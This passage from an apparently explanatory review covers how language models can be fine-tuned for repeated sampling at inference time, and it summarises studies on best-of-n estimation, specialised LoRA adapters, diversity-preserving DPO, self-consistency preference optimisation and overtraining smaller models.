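| Reinforcement learning | vote of 16 | 19.2 | 23.0 |

The last row compares ordinary training with training for a vote of four, which did better at 16 votes than training for a vote of eight. The SFT gain from training for a vote is only 2.3 points and could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2. The pass@64 gain is much less likely to be chance. They did not test on out-of-distribution word problems.

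### Training with fewer answers than the user will draw

A user with one difficult problem may draw hundreds of answers, but drawing hundreds for every training problem is expensive. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, try to train for best-of-n with fewer draws. They assume that the highest rewards for each question follow the upper end of a normal distribution. They then take the best quarter of a small batch and estimate the reward of the best answer in a much larger one as

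$$\mu + \tilde c_N\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in that best quarter. For $N = 128$, $\tilde c_N$ is about 2.7. Training raises this estimate, so it rewards both a high average and a wide spread among the best answers.

Li and colleagues tested the method on instruction-following with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, drawing 64 answers per question in training. After training with the method, the best of 128 answers scored 13.7 on average in the reward model's own units, compared with 12.1 after training with their main GRPO baseline. That baseline omits a step in the usual GRPO formula, dividing by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. A version that includes this step reached 13.1, so the division alone accounts for more than half the gain.

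Their own implementation of Chow and colleagues' method scored 12.0, no better than the main baseline. Their version left out a term that reduces noise and split each batch between choosing the winner and calculating the correction, so the original might have done better.

The method doesn't yet apply directly to problems marked right or wrong, where a normal distribution is a poor model of the rewards. Li and colleagues leave that case to future work, and they didn't test the method on any mathematics, including word problems.

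### Several specialised models

A single model trained for pass@n can still repeat the same approach by chance. If a problem has five distinct approaches and the model uses each equally often, five independent answers cover all five only 3.8 per cent of the time ($5!/5^5$). *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore trains five sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) on one frozen model and draws one answer from each.

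The five adapters are trained together. When *m* of their five answers are correct, one correct answer, chosen at random, gets an advantage of $1 - m/5$, and the other four get zero. An adapter gains most by solving problems that the others miss, so the adapters can specialise without a separate reward for being different.

On Sudoku puzzles, pass@5 rose from 74.2 per cent with one adapter to 80.3 with five. A single adapter with five times the capacity stayed at 74.2, so the gain didn't come from the extra weights alone. Only 6 per cent of the puzzles were solved by all five adapters, while 44 per cent were solved by exactly one. This is good for pass@5 but would be bad for a vote, since often only one adapter would give the right answer. Pass@5 also rose on the other tasks, which included mathematical word problems, but a gain on a training task doesn't show that the model will do better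 on unfamiliar ones.

### Keeping variety in preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also produce more varied answers if the developer changes its penalty. The KL penalty in DPO's underlying objective combines two terms, the cross-entropy, which keeps the model close to the reference model, and the entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each term its own strength:

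$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the cross-entropy. When $\alpha = \beta$, this is ordinary DPO. A larger $\alpha$ gives a model whose best distribution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power below 1 flattens their distribution, the opposite of distribution sharpening. A high sampling temperature instead flattens each token choice separately and soon produces nonsense.

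Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce solutions by two geometric methods, and the preference data favours the first in 60 per cent of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal DPO uses the first method 98.3 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first method is used 88.4 per cent of the time, so the second appears about seven times as often as with $\beta = 0.1$. If only the second method works on a given problem, the model with $\alpha = 0.2$ is much more likely to solve it within a few dozen answers.

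Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences covering chat and reasoning, then drew 128 answers to 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The results varied by difficulty:

- On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best.
- On hard problems, DPO did as well or better with few answers, but the flatter model overtook it with many. With 128 answers to the hard GSM8K problems, it led by 10 per cent. It needed 84 answers to match DPO's score with 128.

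The GSM8K result may depend on very few problems. Slocum and colleagues called a problem hard if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it, and a random set of 200 school problems probably contains few of those. There was also a gain on the hard problems in MATH.

The pattern by difficulty follows from the pass@n factor. On any single problem, the training setting that gives the best chance of solving it with one answer also gives the best chance with 128. Across a whole test, however, when the user draws many answers, flattening does little harm on easy problems because at least one answer will still be right, so the gains on hard problems outweigh the losses.

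UltraFeedback isn't a mathematical training set, so GSM8K and MATH are out-of-distribution in a broad sense. The experiment doesn't test a shift from one kind of word problem to another.

### Getting the benefit of sampling in one answer

Fine-tuning can also be used to make a single answer as good as the one that sampling would have chosen. Two methods from 2024 do this for best-of-n. BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, distils best-of-n into the model, and BoNBoN trains a model to imitate the distribution of best-of-n's winners. With either method, the user can draw one answer instead of many.

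In the running example, a model that perfectly imitated best-of-5 with an exact checker would be right 99 per cent of the time with one answer. Further sampling would be as useful as before, since five answers from the new model would all fail exactly as often as 25 from the old one. In practice, though, training may lose rare solutions.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, train a model on its own votes. Their method, SCPO, needs no answer key:

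1. The model answers each problem eight times. If the leading answer has less than half the votes, SCPO drops the problem.
2. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least common becomes the rejected one.
3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term. Each pair's weight is the difference in votes divided by the number of answers.

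In the problem about Natalia's clips, 72 gets three votes and 24 gets two, so the weight is 0.2. A unanimous vote yields no pair. Prasad and colleagues also had a model write new problems, which is possible because the method doesn't need the correct answers.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model for two rounds and compared several ways of labelling the pairs. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

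| How the pairs were labelled | Round 1, one answer | Round 1, vote of 8 | Round 2, one answer | Round 2, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.2 | 51.8 | – | – |
| Reward model | 48.7 | 70.0 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Votes (SCPO) | 61.0 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 71.1 |
| Known answers | 61.4 | 72.9 | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Known answers, plus votes on new problems | 63.6 | 74.3 | 66.6 | 74.8 |

Training on votes worked almost as well as training on known answers. A single answer after SCPO was 12 points more accurate than a vote before it, so training did more than teach the model to copy the vote. Some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the untrained model had no worked examples in its prompt.

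The second round raised single-answer accuracy by 2.9 points but didn't improve accuracy with voting, because the model had become more consistent and there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. Voting added 10.6 points before training and 7.2 after two rounds. SCPO therefore makes repeated sampling less useful, but voting on the trained model is still worthwhile, as it was after Pang and colleagues' DPO training.

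On MATH, two rounds of fine-tuning raised single-answer accuracy from 14.5 to 19.7 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent using known answers. Accuracy depended on which problems were kept. Dropping problems whose most common answer had under half the votes left about 1,800 pairs and gave 17.4 per cent after one round. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent left fewer than 700 pairs and gave only 14.8 per cent.

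The comparison used the reward model ArmoRM, which had been trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Both tests were therefore in-distribution for it, but votes still produced better pairs. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles unfamiliar to ArmoRM, training on its pairs left accuracy almost unchanged (11.6 per cent before, 11.3 after), while SCPO raised it to 17.0 per cent after one round and 18.1 after two.

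However, the ZebraLogic results don't show that the SCPO model transfers, because Prasad and colleagues trained it on the test puzzles, without their solutions, as these are the only public ones. They didn't test it on out-of-distribution word problems.

### Planning pretraining and sampling together

If a developer knows how many answers users will draw, that can affect the size of the model as well as its fine-tuning. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose the number of parameters $P$, the number of pretraining tokens $D$ and the number of answers $n$ together, within two budgets:

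$$6PD \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Pn \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

Pretraining uses computation, and so does each token position when the model writes *n* answers. A smaller model takes less computation to run, so the user can draw more answers from it with the same amount of computation.

The Chinchilla rule, a common guide for pretraining, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues fitted curves to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and found that, when users sample repeatedly, it is better to train a much smaller model on far more tokens than the rule recommends. On artificial arithmetic questions, a heavily trained model with 37 million parameters reached a pass@k of 57.9 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for the best model under the Chinchilla rule, which had 901 million parameters. The inference budget allowed about 27 answers from the small model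 but only one from the large model.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three sets of science and general knowledge questions, though the best models were somewhat less extreme. The comparison uses pass@k, so if a vote or a weak verifier had to pick the answer, 27 answers from a poor model could be much less useful than one from a better model. Roberts and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution word problems, and their models are far smaller than those people normally use for mathematics.
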